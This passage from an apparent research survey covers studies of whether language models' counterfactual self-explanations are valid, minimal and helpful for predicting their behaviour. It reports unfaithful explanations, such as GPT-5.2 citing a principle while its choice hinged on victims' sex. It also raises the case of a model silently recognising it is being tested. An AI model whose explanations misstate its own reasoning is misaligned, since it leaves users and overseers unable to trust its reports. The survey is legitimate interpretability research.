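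This explanation has the same form as "an income of 42 would have brought approval", but it is produced differently. Growing Spheres and iFlip run the explained model on x′ before reporting it, which checks that the counterfactual is valid. When a language model writes the explanation, nobody has yet run it on a patient with a blood pressure of 110, so the number it gives may be wrong.

A user can check a counterfactual that a language model writes about its own decision by giving the altered case to the same model in a new conversation, where the earlier answer can't influence the new one. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that models sometimes struggled to write counterfactuals, and that when they did write one, they often didn't give the altered case the answer they had said it would get.

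### Asking a model for its smallest change

Validity is easy to check, but measuring how close an edit is to the smallest valid one requires knowing the smallest one. Mayne and colleagues made this possible by writing small tables out as text for three prediction tasks. The first used age and education to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The second used a house's area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether it costs more than $1.5 million. The third used age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol to predict whether a patient has heart disease. Each task had between 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases, and the researchers asked each model about every case. The answers gave them the model's complete decision boundary and the closest counterfactual for each case.

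They measured distance with Gower's distance, the average over all features of

size of the change / range of the feature

The number of bedrooms ranges from 1 to 5, so one extra bedroom is a quarter of that feature's range, or 0.0625 after averaging over the four features. The excess distance is the distance to the model's counterfactual minus the distance to the closest valid one, and a value of 1 would span the whole dataset.

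The seven models tested included GPT-4.1, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each was given some prompts that requested only a revised case that would have changed the answer. Other prompts requested the smallest such revision and included an explanation of how to measure its size. The table shows averages over all seven models.

| Task | Request | Valid | Excess distance of valid answers | Exactly the smallest change |
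|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | Any change | 96% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When the models were free to make any change, they mostly made very large ones. To get a price above $1.5 million, o3 returned the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. That house has 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Almost any model would give it a high price, so the answer reveals almost nothing about o3 in particular.

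When asked for the smallest change, the models usually proposed one that did not reach the boundary. The low excess distances in these rows include only the valid answers, which came mainly from cases already close to the boundary.

Mayne and colleagues looked for simpler reasons for the failure. Results were much the same with twenty different wordings of the request and with three other distance functions. Unstable answers weren't the cause either, since 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's invalid counterfactuals on the income question stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of that question. Arithmetic wasn't the obstacle for the stronger models, as o3 was right every time it had to pick the closest of four houses.

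A more likely reason is that the models don't work out how they would answer the altered question. Mayne and colleagues found that, in 30 reasoning traces, one DeepSeek model compared distances correctly but treated the boundary as belonging to another system that it couldn't examine. Telling it to predict its own answers for at least five candidates raised validity on the house data only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

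Mayne and colleagues obtained the correct answers by querying the same models with a program, so a short program would have found the smallest change every time. A language model that can call a copy of itself could do the same, but its explanation would then come from that computation.

### Longer texts and larger models

In 2026, Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on ordinary text. The models classified film reviews and judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each model then had to make the smallest edit to the text that would change its own answer, and a further run checked the result.

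Flip rates rose with model size, by about 12 percentage points per doubling. On film reviews, they went from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, and from 12% to 87% for Qwen. On the sentence pairs, the largest models reached 89% and 94%.

These rates are far above the 20% to 36% in the table, although both studies asked for minimal edits. This is probably because it is easy to change more of a film review than necessary. One example from Kalyvas and colleagues starts with "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." The counterfactual calls the film engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. This takes seven word edits in a sentence of 11 words, a closeness of 0.36. Changing two words might have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues do not claim that their edits are the smallest possible, so their flip rates are compatible with the 2025 result.

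They also measured the share of edits that fell on words human annotators had marked as evidence, which was between 50% and 59% for the largest models. When a model had to list the key words before editing, this share was the highest of the three prompts tested in 15 of 20 settings, and so was closeness. The flip rate did not consistently improve, so the explanations looked more sensible without becoming more accurate. Agreement with people is also a doubtful goal for an explanation, because a model may rely on words that people would not consider evidence. An accurate counterfactual for the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" would change that word, which no annotator would have marked.

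It is still unclear whether newer models do better. Kalyvas and colleagues used models from 2024, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success at finding small valid changes. Neither study covers the leading models of 2026.

### Whether an explanation helps to predict other answers

Researchers have used a different test on more recent models, measuring whether a written explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers to altered inputs. They call this counterfactual simulatability. The reader sees a case, the model's answer and an altered case, and predicts the model's new answer, once without the explanation and once with it.

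Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The cases came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and five other language models acted as readers. The altered cases were real ones that differed from the original in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues avoided random word insertions because these drift away from natural data, the same weakness as LIME's deletions. They scored each explanation by the share of the possible improvement it delivered:

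gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. Larger models did better in the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

This doesn't contradict the poor results for smallest changes, because an explanation can help a reader predict better than guessing without locating the decision boundary exactly, as a smallest change must. Suppose a language model rejected applicant A and wrote that her income was too low for her debts. A reader could predict from this that a much higher income would bring approval, but wouldn't learn whether the threshold was 42 or 45.

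Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers made the wrong prediction after seeing them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Its choice therefore depended on the sex of the victims, which its explanation had left out.

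*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's answers to yes/no questions that require general knowledge. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points when a weaker model read the explanations and by about 15 when a stronger one did. The gain also depended on how the questions were altered. On one type of altered question, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, which is worse than a coin toss, presumably because it could decline to guess. Explanations may therefore have raised accuracy partly by leading it to guess more often.

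A list of important words put into sentences seems to help readers less than a written rationale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares the two, and according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), rationales give readers a substantially stronger signal. The second paper also warns that a language model acting as the reader can predict the answer without using the explanation. Human readers would be a better test, but such studies are hard to run on a large scale.

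### Running the edit, and what a model knows about itself

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, use experiments to explain language models' behaviour. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to real prompts. Another language model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Each investigation costs one to two dollars. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigating model renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Language models' answers often vary somewhat at random, so an edit changes how often a behaviour occurs rather than switching it fully on or off.

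Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether anything can replace these experiments. Three tools that read a model's internal activations did not help another model predict which edits would matter. Training a model to predict how edits change its own behaviour worked better, bringing it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger outside model. When models were trained to write explanations, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because their specific claims were often wrong.

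Researchers disagree about whether a model has any inside knowledge of its own behaviour. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain from the explanations fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) likewise found that Qwen3-8B was the best at predicting how changes to its own internal activations would affect its output. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the same data about one of them, the other predicted its behaviour just as well. The outside models in Mayne and colleagues' test had no such training, so any inside knowledge may be modest, and another model may be able to make up for lacking it if trained on enough examples.

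This dispute matters little to anyone who can edit the prompt and run the model again. Inside knowledge would matter most where no edit can change only the factor in question. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of whether a model behaved as it did because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. A written explanation would also be hardest to check in such a case.
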